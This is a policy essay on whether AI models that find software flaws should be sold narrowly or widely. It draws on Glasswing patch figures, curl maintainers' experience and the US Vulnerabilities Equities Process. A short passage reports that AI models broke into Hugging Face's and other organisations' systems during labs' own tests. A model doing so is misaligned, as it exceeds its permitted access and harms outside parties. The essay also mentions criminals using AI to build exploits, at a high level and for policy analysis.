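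Other forecasts from the spring were similar or vaguer. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, spoke in April of preparing for wide availability in "6, 12, 24 months". Bruce Schneier said in June that other models would match Mythos within months, and open-source ones slightly later (*'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*). *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes governments warned the same month that such models were months away. Schneier was probably closest. Anyone planning around a restricted model should now assume the shortest of these timelines.

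### What attackers have used so far

The broadest data on real attacks come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026) reports the study's main figures in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record. Disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

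That is an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports growth of almost 100%, presumably from a different baseline. Disclosures grew even faster, but they are a poor measure of danger because defenders often found and reported the flaws themselves. AI does seem to find serious flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the AI-discovered flaws in the study let an attacker run code on a machine remotely.

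Google attributes the rise in exploitation to fast attacks on known flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days. In one case, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined within a week. Google says attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures, the same method that worked on Firefox. This complicates the case for giving defenders a head start, because they use it to find and fix flaws, and each published fix shows attackers where to look.

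The study does not tie the rise to any restricted model. The individual cases mostly point to widely available ones:

- In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). This was months before Mythos Preview.
- In May 2026 Google identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with AI. It bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own errors probably got in the way, as SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports. Google did not think they had used its Gemini model, according to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.
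- Google's May report also covered malware that called on Gemini, which anyone can buy, and state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia that used AI to research flaws (The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*).
- On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop, the attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.
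- On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Resold access could in principle include an account from a restricted programme, but the British warning contains no evidence that it did. The British agency's description of the attacks is evidence against blaming GLM-5.3 for the rise, even though the rise began just after Z.ai published that model. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers don't need a model that can write a browser exploit to carry out attacks like these.

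This supports Joshua Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercrime back. He says criminals gain most from a private AI agent that can help at every stage of a break-in without a lab monitoring its use. An open-weight model provides that even if it is months behind the frontier.

Supporters of restricted sale can answer that attackers used cheap models because they couldn't get Mythos, in which case the policy worked. The evidence so far can't confirm this, since attackers would also have used other models if the restriction had been unnecessary. But it suggests that restriction matters most for hardened targets, such as browsers and well-run networks, because a better model helps attackers most there. Restriction does little to protect an organisation that leaves known flaws unpatched.

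### Attacks that no customer asked for

During AI labs' own tests in 2026, their models broke into the systems of Hugging Face and at least one other outside organisation. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. These break-ins happened before or apart from any sale, so restricting who could buy the models could not have prevented them. Even a lab that sells a model to nobody has to be able to contain it.

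## Which defenders gain and which lose when access is narrow

A hospital without access to Claude Mythos Preview still benefits when Mozilla fixes flaws the model found in Firefox, as long as the hospital installs the update.

The hospital may also run a booking program that a contractor wrote years ago, or a server that somebody set up with the wrong permissions. Apple and Microsoft won't find flaws in these by scanning their own code. Someone with a capable model has to check the hospital's own systems, and if only a few organisations have the model, probably nobody will.

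How much narrow access hurts defenders therefore depends on where the dangerous flaws are and whether fixes for shared software reach its users. Project Glasswing has produced many relevant figures, but they are easy to misread.

### What the Glasswing counts cover

In May Anthropic reported that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its partners' own products, but did not say how many the partners had fixed. Anthropic had also scanned open-source projects itself and reported 530 serious flaws to them. Six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 75 of those, or about 14%. Dividing the 75 patches by the 10,000 flaws would give a misleading fix rate of less than 1%, because the two figures cover different software.

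Those open-source figures leave out less serious flaws. Across all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by the same day and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its public dashboard, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects.

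| Period or date | Software and severity | Found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 22 May | Partners' own, high or critical | Over 10,000 | Not needed | No public count |
| To 22 May | Open source, high or critical | 6,202 candidates | 530 | 75 |
| To 22 May | Open source, all severities | 23,019 candidates | 1,596 | 97 |
| April to July | Partners' own, all severities | At least 129,000 | Not needed | No public count |
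| To 2 November | Open source, all severities | 37,966 candidates, of which 6,009 confirmed | 5,087 | 629 |

A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has found, whether or not anyone has checked it. Between May and November, the share of reported open-source flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%.

The figure of 129,000 comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). It is based on a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high if the partners who answered had the most to report. Outsiders can't check because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software without appearing in Anthropic's public list.

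Still, the partners seem to have gained a lot. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. Their customers also benefit if they install the updates. This is the best evidence that selling to only a few buyers can protect other people too.

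### How many of the flaws matter

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing since April and thinks the results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers have exploited two of them. Garrity also found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, its public list of findings, up just 15 since September.

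The last of these numbers looks too low. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. By November it showed 629. On that measure, maintainers added 208 fixes in the period, not 15. Garrity is right to complain that the ledger and the dashboard don't match, but the ledger is a poor basis for calling the programme a failure.

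Garrity also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another Anthropic finding, so most of these are not evidence that other researchers found the same flaws. Developers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for Garrity's worry.

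The low number of exploited flaws is consistent with either a very successful programme or a pointless one, because nobody will exploit a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers learn of it.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to answer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic's headline accuracy figure, 94.2% in November, doesn't settle this because it measures how often outside firms agreed that a bug was real. It also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach them.

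### What the models found in curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, has given the most detailed account from a maintainer. Curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in products such as phones, cars and servers.

Anthropic offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Stenberg (2026) says in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* that he signed the contract and waited for weeks but never got access. Someone who had access scanned curl for him instead. The scan flagged five vulnerabilities, but curl's developers found that one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

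In November curl tried again through OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects on request. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed five, all of low severity. They judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no bug at all. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

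The model found something wrong in 41 of 45 cases, which is impressive for code that people have examined for decades. It was much worse at telling a bug from a security problem. The developers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so a few of the 36 that fell short might have passed a year earlier. Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium, so it had not oversold them.

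Curl is probably a hard test for any model, because so many people already examine it. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026, compared with six from the two Anthropic scans. He says AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the last few months. Few of the people who sent them can have had access to Mythos. For a program this popular, outsiders with ordinary models seem to have found most of the vulnerabilities, which counts in favour of wide access.

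Yet Stenberg didn't much mind losing direct access. He wrote that he had little time to experiment with prompts, and that a good first report was useful whoever produced it. A maintainer in that position needs the results, and time to deal with them, more than access to the model.

### Why checking and patching became the bottleneck

AI models have sped up finding flaws far more than the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, work out whether an attacker could reach it, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a fix that doesn't break anything else and release it.

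By November, the six outside firms that check candidates for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966, about one in six. Anthropic now sends many reports without that check, sometimes because maintainers ask for them. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by then, 3,225 had gone directly to maintainers, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms. Skipping the outside check gets reports out faster, but it shifts the checking from paid professionals to maintainers, who are often volunteers. In November Anthropic also removed many duplicates from its count of reported flaws, so some maintainers had presumably read about the same bug twice.

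The models can also write patches, but this does not solve the problem. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, runs a programme called Athena that has collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company writes that generating fixes "was never the bottleneck" and that disclosing them responsibly is. Chainguard sells help with this, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but Stenberg's experience is similar. Some of the patches that came with his 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. AI-written patches can also introduce new flaws, so somebody who knows the code has to read them.

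Flaws get fixed faster when the people who receive the report own the code and are paid to maintain it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in the spring, its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. By about the same time, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The comparison is rough, because the companies' flaws may have been simpler. But the weaker public model led to many more fixes, which Anthropic attributes largely to the companies fixing their own code.

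Help with fixing bugs also matters. Trail of Bits, OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, lists 1,357 confirmed bugs in 70 open-source codebases, and maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or about a third. Anthropic's share is 12%, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Anthropic's includes unconfirmed reports. Trail of Bits' specialists prepare fixes as well as reports, which probably explains some of the difference.

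The case for wide access therefore depends on who gets the better model and whose code they check. Companies that use it on their own code have staff to fix what they find, but more researchers using it on the same popular projects would add to a queue of reports that maintainers already can't clear.

### How volunteers coped

Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The developers worked on neglected features and took holidays, and several other open-source projects followed their example. Curl still supported its paying customers during the break, which Stenberg thought might persuade worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did.

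The reports resumed in August. Curl's October release fixed 22 flaws, and the developers brought it forward by a few weeks because one flaw was severe. They had published only two flaws that serious since 2021.

Stenberg says the invented, AI-written reports he used to complain about have practically disappeared since the spring. The reports that replaced them take more work because they are mostly accurate, so the developers can't dismiss them. He writes that every key maintainer feels overloaded.

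On 26 October the project therefore began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Anyone can now see these reports before a fix exists and help assess them or write the patches. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to use the flaws, but he accepts the risk because the flaws are minor. That reason is less reassuring than it used to be. Rocky Giglio of Cloud Security Pros warns in Alspach (2026), *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, that attackers can use AI to combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

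Anthropic's credits for open-source developers are useful for scanning and for drafting patches, but they don't pay a maintainer to read the results.

### When a fix exposes people who don't install it

A published patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately searches them for mistakes and for similar flaws nearby, and attackers can do the same.

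Customers who update within a day gain from almost every patch, but those who take three months can end up worse off, at least for a while, because the patch makes public a flaw that almost nobody knew about. When a Glasswing partner puts five times as many patches into a release, it also gives attackers five times as many clues about machines that lack the update.

Some organisations stay exposed even when a fix is free for everyone to download, because they can't simply install it. Stenberg describes a meeting with IT staff from a huge US power infrastructure company. Their security scanner had found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder, and they asked him to upgrade it. The copy had several publicly known flaws, which curl's developers had already fixed in a new version. But another program had installed this copy, and only that program's maker could safely replace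 it. Stenberg couldn't upgrade it for them, so he advised them to find out which program it was.

Chainguard found many cases that are harder to notice, because developers often fix a flaw in the newest version of their software without announcing it or giving it a catalogue number. Security scanners then miss the flaw, and people keep running the old version. The developers usually won't repair old versions, since they may have rewritten that part of the code years ago. Chainguard has begun publishing patches for such versions, starting with about 50 low-risk flaws.

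Wide access would have the same problem. It would produce at least as many patches, and the same customers would be slow to install them. Still, a shared fix helps hospitals and utilities less than the number of patched flaws suggests.

### Who loses most

Glasswing's June expansion reached power, water and healthcare, but Anthropic looked for new members where a breach could cause far more harm than one at a county hospital would. Access for operators outside the United States also depends on what the US government allows.

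A small clinic that buys all its software probably loses little when access is narrow, because it has no code of its own to scan and nobody to run the model.

The loss is greater for mid-sized organisations, such as a regional bank, a university or a company whose software runs in a few hundred factories. They are large enough to be worth attacking but too small to seem critical. They have a lot of their own code, which no Glasswing partner will ever scan, and engineers who could fix the flaws a model found.

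Claude Security reduces this loss because its customers can have the restricted model scan their code. It doesn't replace a tester who needs to attack a whole network, since many dangerous mistakes are in how systems connect, not in any one program's code.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The choice between narrow and wide access is partly a trade between reaching more flaws and having longer to fix them. A simple formula makes the trade easier to see:

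Share of flaws fixed = c × (1 − 2^(−L/h))

Here c is the share of all dangerous flaws that the buyers can reach, in their own systems or in software they supply to others. L is the head start in months, and h is the number of months defenders take to fix half of the flaws within reach. A quarter of those flaws remain after 2h months, an eighth after 3h months, and so on.

Every number in the following table is invented, including h. Anthropic's two-week average for patching a serious flaw can't be used as h, because it presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, and most flaws did not have one.

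| Invented case | c | L | h | Share fixed before attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | 0.4 | 6 | 3 | 30% |
| Wide access | 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 40% |
| Wide access, capability leaks quickly | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 17% |
| Wide access, overloaded maintainers | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 23% |
| Narrow access, fast patching | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 39% |
| Wide access, fast patching | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 70% |

If buyers fix half of their remaining reachable flaws every three months, a six-month head start with narrow access lets them fix three quarters of the 40% they can reach, or 30% of all flaws. Wide access cuts the head start to three months but doubles the share of flaws that buyers can reach to 80%, so they fix 40% of the total. If the head start with wide access falls to one month, they fix only 17%. Buyers fix the same share under wide and narrow access when the wide head start is about two months.

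The bottleneck can also reverse the result. Suppose wide access still gives defenders a three-month head start, but the extra reports swamp maintainers and raise h, the time needed to fix half the flaws, from three months to six. Wide access then fixes 23% of flaws, less than narrow access does. It loses its advantage once h exceeds about 4.4 months. If defenders instead cut h to one month, wide access fixes 70% and narrow access 39%, and even a one-month head start would let wide access match narrow access. Faster patching therefore strengthens the case for selling widely.

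The example assumes that selling to more people shortens the head start. That is true if attackers get the capability through stolen accounts, jailbreaks or copying. It is much less true if they are waiting for another developer to release an open-weight model. Many seem to have been doing so in 2026, when the measured head start in exploit writing was a little under five months. If the head start L were the same under narrow and wide access, defenders would fix twice as many flaws with wide access, unless the extra reports slowed everyone down.

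The formula also counts a trivial bug in curl the same as a flaw that lets someone take over a bank. It treats a flaw as fixed regardless of how many people have installed the patch, and it ignores the harm a patch can do to those who haven't. It leaves out the new flaws developers introduce while they fix old ones, and it assumes that attackers all catch up on the same day and that defenders stop patching when they do. A total of 40% could mean that every organisation has fixed 40% of its flaws, or that large companies have fixed nearly all of theirs and the county hospital has fixed none.

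## Whether governments would disclose the flaws they find

Mozilla fixes the flaws it learns of in Firefox because it gains nothing from leaving them in place. A spy agency that finds a flaw can tell Mozilla, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to read a foreign official's files. The flaw is useful to the agency only while Firefox stays unpatched, and during that time anyone else who finds it can use it against any Firefox user.

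Selling only to governments means relying on them to get shared software fixed, and they can rarely do that without disclosing the flaws they find.

### One agency with two jobs

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and also helps protect American ones. Dean Ball argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that, among the fully legitimate users of a model like Mythos, only governments sometimes benefit when the world's software is less secure. Companies that maintain software almost always want to fix its flaws. Ball wants the United States to have powerful hacking abilities and doesn't blame it for keeping some flaws secret. But an overreaction to Mythos would probably mean more state control of these models, which would favour governments even though they sometimes have a reason to leave flaws unfixed.

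Ball also expects Mythos to uncover some flaws that the US government already knew about and kept from the software's makers. If Microsoft has the model, it may fix a flaw that American spies were using. Ball would happily accept that, but an intelligence agency might not. A government that approves a lab's customers could protect its secrets by refusing to approve software makers. Ball doesn't suggest that this was why the White House refused, in the spring, to let more infrastructure operators have Mythos, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

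Governments have a serious case for keeping some flaws secret. An agency that uses a flaw against a few chosen targets does little harm to other users, and it may learn of a planned attack. The greater danger is that a criminal or a hostile state finds the same flaw while the agency is keeping it secret. The case for secrecy therefore depends largely on how often that happens.

### From a secret policy to a public charter

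The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day it holds or keep it for its own operations. The "equities" are different agencies' interests in the flaw. The process goes back to January 2008, when President George W. Bush signed a classified directive ordering agencies to plan how they would use offensive capabilities to defend American systems. A working group then drew up a policy on vulnerabilities, which the government adopted in February 2010.

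Agencies mostly ignored the VEP for its first few years. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held between 2010 and 2013. It did so internally, without the other agencies that the policy was supposed to involve. The policy was classified, so the public could not have known this.

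In December 2013, a panel President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks recommended that the government normally get zero-days fixed quickly and keep them only in rare cases. Peter Swire, who later compared the Mythos restrictions to the encryption fight, was one of the panel's five members.

The VEP became public in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that websites use to encrypt traffic. The flaw had existed since 2012. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it for spying. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, it revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and said the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" them.

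A lawsuit led the government to release the charter in 2016. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part, that nobody seemed to represent the public and that no outsider oversaw the decisions.

The Trump administration published a revised charter in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported growing concern at the time that the government was hoarding flaws, after it had lost control of classified hacking tools, the best known of which is EternalBlue. The new charter put the National Security Council (NSC) in charge and gave priority to the public's interest in secure systems unless the government had a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Congress has put only the reporting requirements into law, so a president can still rewrite the rest of the policy.

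### How one flaw goes through the process

Suppose an NSA analyst finds an unknown flaw in a router that American dentists and foreign ministries both use.

1. The NSA sends a description to the VEP secretariat, which is itself part of the NSA, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They have five days to say whether the decision would affect their own work.
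3. If the agencies disagree, they discuss it and can call on experts. If they still can't agree, the Equities Review Board votes.
4. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to more senior officials through the NSC.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell the router's maker. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again a year later.

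The board moves faster if the government learns that criminals or foreign spies are using the flaw. Members then have one business day to decide whether to disclose it, but by then somebody has probably already been attacked.

Ten departments and agencies have seats on the board under the 2017 charter: the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. Defense's members include the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Treasury and Commerce have good reasons to worry about banks and businesses, so the board represents more than intelligence interests, but no software company or hospital has a seat.

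Members consider how many people use the router, how badly an attacker could hurt them, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether the maker could fix it and owners would install the patch. They weigh these factors against how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work and whether an agency could get the same information another way. They also consider the damage to relations with American companies and foreign governments if the secret came out.

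Katie Moussouris, who used to lead security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging these risks. Even Microsoft struggles to judge them for its own products, because other companies build its code into medical devices and bank machines without its knowledge. A government board reviewing a flaw in a company's router presumably knows even less about where the router's code is used.

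The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or let the maker know by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

An agency doesn't have to submit a zero-day for the board's review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a similar arrangement. It does have to tell the board's chair about the flaw and tell the members how many flaws it has kept out of the review. The exemption for purchases is a bad fit for the purpose of the process, because sellers want such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers. The board therefore doesn't review the flaws that other people are most likely to have.

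### What the government has published

The government used to say that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws that went through the VEP, but it gave no counts. The first count came in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden published in early 2025. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the board had chosen to keep the other ten secret in earlier years.

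If 39 were 90% of that year's total, the government would have kept only about four. But the ten older flaws suggest it had built up a larger stockpile, and the public doesn't know how long it had kept them or how many more it still holds. The 90% figure also leaves out flaws that were exempt from the process. And it gives a minor bug the same weight as a flaw that could unlock every phone in the country, although an agency would most want to keep the most powerful flaws.

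The public count omits how many flaws agencies submitted, kept or exempted. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public also doesn't know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote those with defensive ones. ODNI can't say how many of the disclosed flaws software makers have since patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, even though the program's purpose is to get flaws fixed.

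It would be particularly useful to know why the board changed its mind about the ten older flaws. If the reason was that attackers had started using them, that would be direct evidence of how often other people find flaws the government is keeping secret.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already holds in secret. The best evidence about real stockpiles comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND Corporation. Ablon and Bogart got rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They worked out which of the underlying flaws had become public, and used the statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive.

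In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the collection. The figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after its discovery, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted which flaws would last, though their sample may have been too small to detect one. Without a reliable predictor, a board would struggle to estimate the chance of rediscovery case by case, as it is supposed to do.

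Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset "small and potentially idiosyncratic". It also notes that the study measures how often flaws become public, while critics of the VEP worry more about rivals finding them. A foreign spy agency that finds a flaw the US is keeping secret won't publish it, so rediscovery by the most worrying rivals may never appear in the data.

Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who thought the estimated lifetimes were too long and put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. Ablon and Bogart's data partly support this, since exploits the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because other people had them too.

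*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate among bugs reported to software makers. It covered more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. A flaw counted as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently. The overall rate was 12.7%, and the individual rates ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, except for OpenSSL, at about 3%.

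That is the paper's revised version, from October. The original figures from July, as reported by Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, were 15% to 20% of more than 4,300 flaws. The researchers then found that some of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting the same bug twice, so they checked the records by hand and removed these. They also dropped a section on the intelligence agencies' flaws. The original had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, a claim that people still sometimes repeat.

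The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. Bug hunters who report to Google often use similar tools on the same popular programs, so they should find the same flaws more often than spies who look for obscure ones. But Herr and colleagues could count only duplicate reports that arrived before the flaw became public, which probably made their figure too low. The true rediscovery rate for a government's stockpile could easily be between the two estimates.

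If the yearly rate is r and stays constant, a flaw remains unique for five years with probability (1 − r)^5. The differences between the estimates grow quickly over that time:

| Yearly rate (r) | Source of the rate | Still unique after five years | Lost in the first year from a stockpile of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart | 75% | About 6 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 51% | About 13 |
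| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of the original range | 33% | 20 |
| 50% | Invented | 3% | 50 |

Even at the lowest rate, an agency with 100 secret flaws would expect outsiders to find about six of them within a year, and it couldn't know in advance which six. Trey Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that if the rate was as high as his team had found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

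The formula is only an approximation, because rediscovery tends to happen early. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. A flaw that has stayed secret for three years is therefore probably safer to withhold than one an agency found last week.

The chance that an exploit still works after five years is separate from the 75% figure, and probably lower. If exploits stop working at a steady rate and last 6.9 years on average, only about 48% still work after five years, so an agency that keeps a flaw that long has about an even chance of ending up with nothing usable. Some exploits stop working without a rival finding the flaw, for example when a software maker rewrites the faulty code without noticing that it was dangerous.

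### What AI does to the rate

Suppose a program contains N flaws that a good searcher could find, and people outside the agency together find k of them at random each year. The chance that they find a particular flaw the agency is keeping secret that year is k/N.

Monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August 2026, according to data from Google Threat Intelligence Group. If k doubles and N stays the same, r doubles too. Ablon and Bogart's rate then becomes 11.4%, and a flaw's chance of staying unique for five years falls from 75% to 55%. With Herr and colleagues' revised rate, that chance falls from 51% to 23%.

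The pool of findable flaws, N, probably grows, because better models can find flaws that nobody could have found before. If it grows as fast as the number of discoveries, r may barely change. These counts also cover all software, and the flaws that agencies keep may be harder to find than most.

But people who use the same models are more likely to find the same flaws than if they searched at random. Copies of Claude run by Anthropic often found the same flaws, and separate organisations can too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found a critical one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently reported the same flaws. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and researchers are more likely to hear about a flaw that two groups found than about one that only one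 person found.

Ablon and Bogart offer a reason to expect the collision rate to rise for government stockpiles in particular. They thought collisions might be rare because private exploit developers used different methods from people who reported bugs publicly. Automatic testing often finds different flaws from those an expert finds by reading the code. Language models also read code, and anyone can now rent one. If Ablon and Bogart's explanation is right, AI removes part of what made the stockpiled flaws hard for others to find.

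Under restricted sale, a government's decision to keep a flaw secret could become outdated before anyone has to review it. Only about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April, so few others were likely to find the flaws it found, which would have made those flaws tempting to keep secret. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which might find the same flaws. But a board that decided in April to keep a flaw secret wouldn't have to review that decision until the following April, unless the government noticed an attack first.

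Private researchers are moving to shorter disclosure deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, will cut the time between telling a software maker about a flaw and disclosing it publicly to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The maker can start on a fix as soon as Project Zero reports the flaw, but if a government stockpiles the flaw instead, the maker doesn't know there is anything to fix.

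AI also makes it cheaper for an agency to replace a flaw it discloses. If it can find another way into the same router for a few thousand dollars, it loses little by disclosing the one it has. But if there are always more flaws to find, disclosing one protects the public less, as Ablon and Bogart point out. I think the case for disclosure is still stronger for software whose makers are using AI to find and fix flaws, since the number remaining should eventually fall.

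### The proposal to move beyond the VEP

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue that AI will discover so many flaws that the United States must change how it keeps them for offensive operations. Daniel oversaw the Vulnerabilities Equities Process at the White House, and Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, has studied it for years. They recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's maker.

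The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, or about three a month. Anthropic alone reported 5,087 open-source flaws between the spring and early November of 2026. If an agency found flaws at a tenth of that pace, the VEP's review board would face roughly 70 new cases a month. The board's ten departments can't seriously debate that many, so they would have to settle most cases by a general rule.

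The default rule would then matter more than any vote. The government could disclose every flaw unless an agency made a case for an exception, or keep every flaw secret unless someone objected. In an early 2025 interview with Zero Day, Healey warned that the Trump administration might switch from a presumption of disclosure to one of secrecy. The administration had promised to expand government hacking, which would increase the demand for zero-days.

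In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Healey also thinks AI may bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused most incidents. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer crippled internet traffic around the world, and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week while it patched its systems. If such attacks return, a secret flaw in common software could harm users everywhere within hours, and a yearly review would be far too slow.

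Rapid7, a security company, has also called for updates to the VEP as part of a wider set of proposals on AI and vulnerabilities. Melissa Hathaway, who led Bush's 2008 cybersecurity initiative, argues that disclosure has to become a coordinated national and international effort. Her article, summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), examines the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in cyberspace and the emergence, in both the United States and China, of AI that can find flaws.

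Software makers' backlog of unpatched flaws is a weak argument for keeping new ones secret, because a maintainer who knows about a dangerous flaw can at least prioritize it. Open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by November, so a defender of the current system could argue that software makers can't handle a thousand more from the NSA. The backlog is a good reason to send a patch with each report, which an agency with a capable model could often do.

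### Flaws that an agency finds with a lab's model

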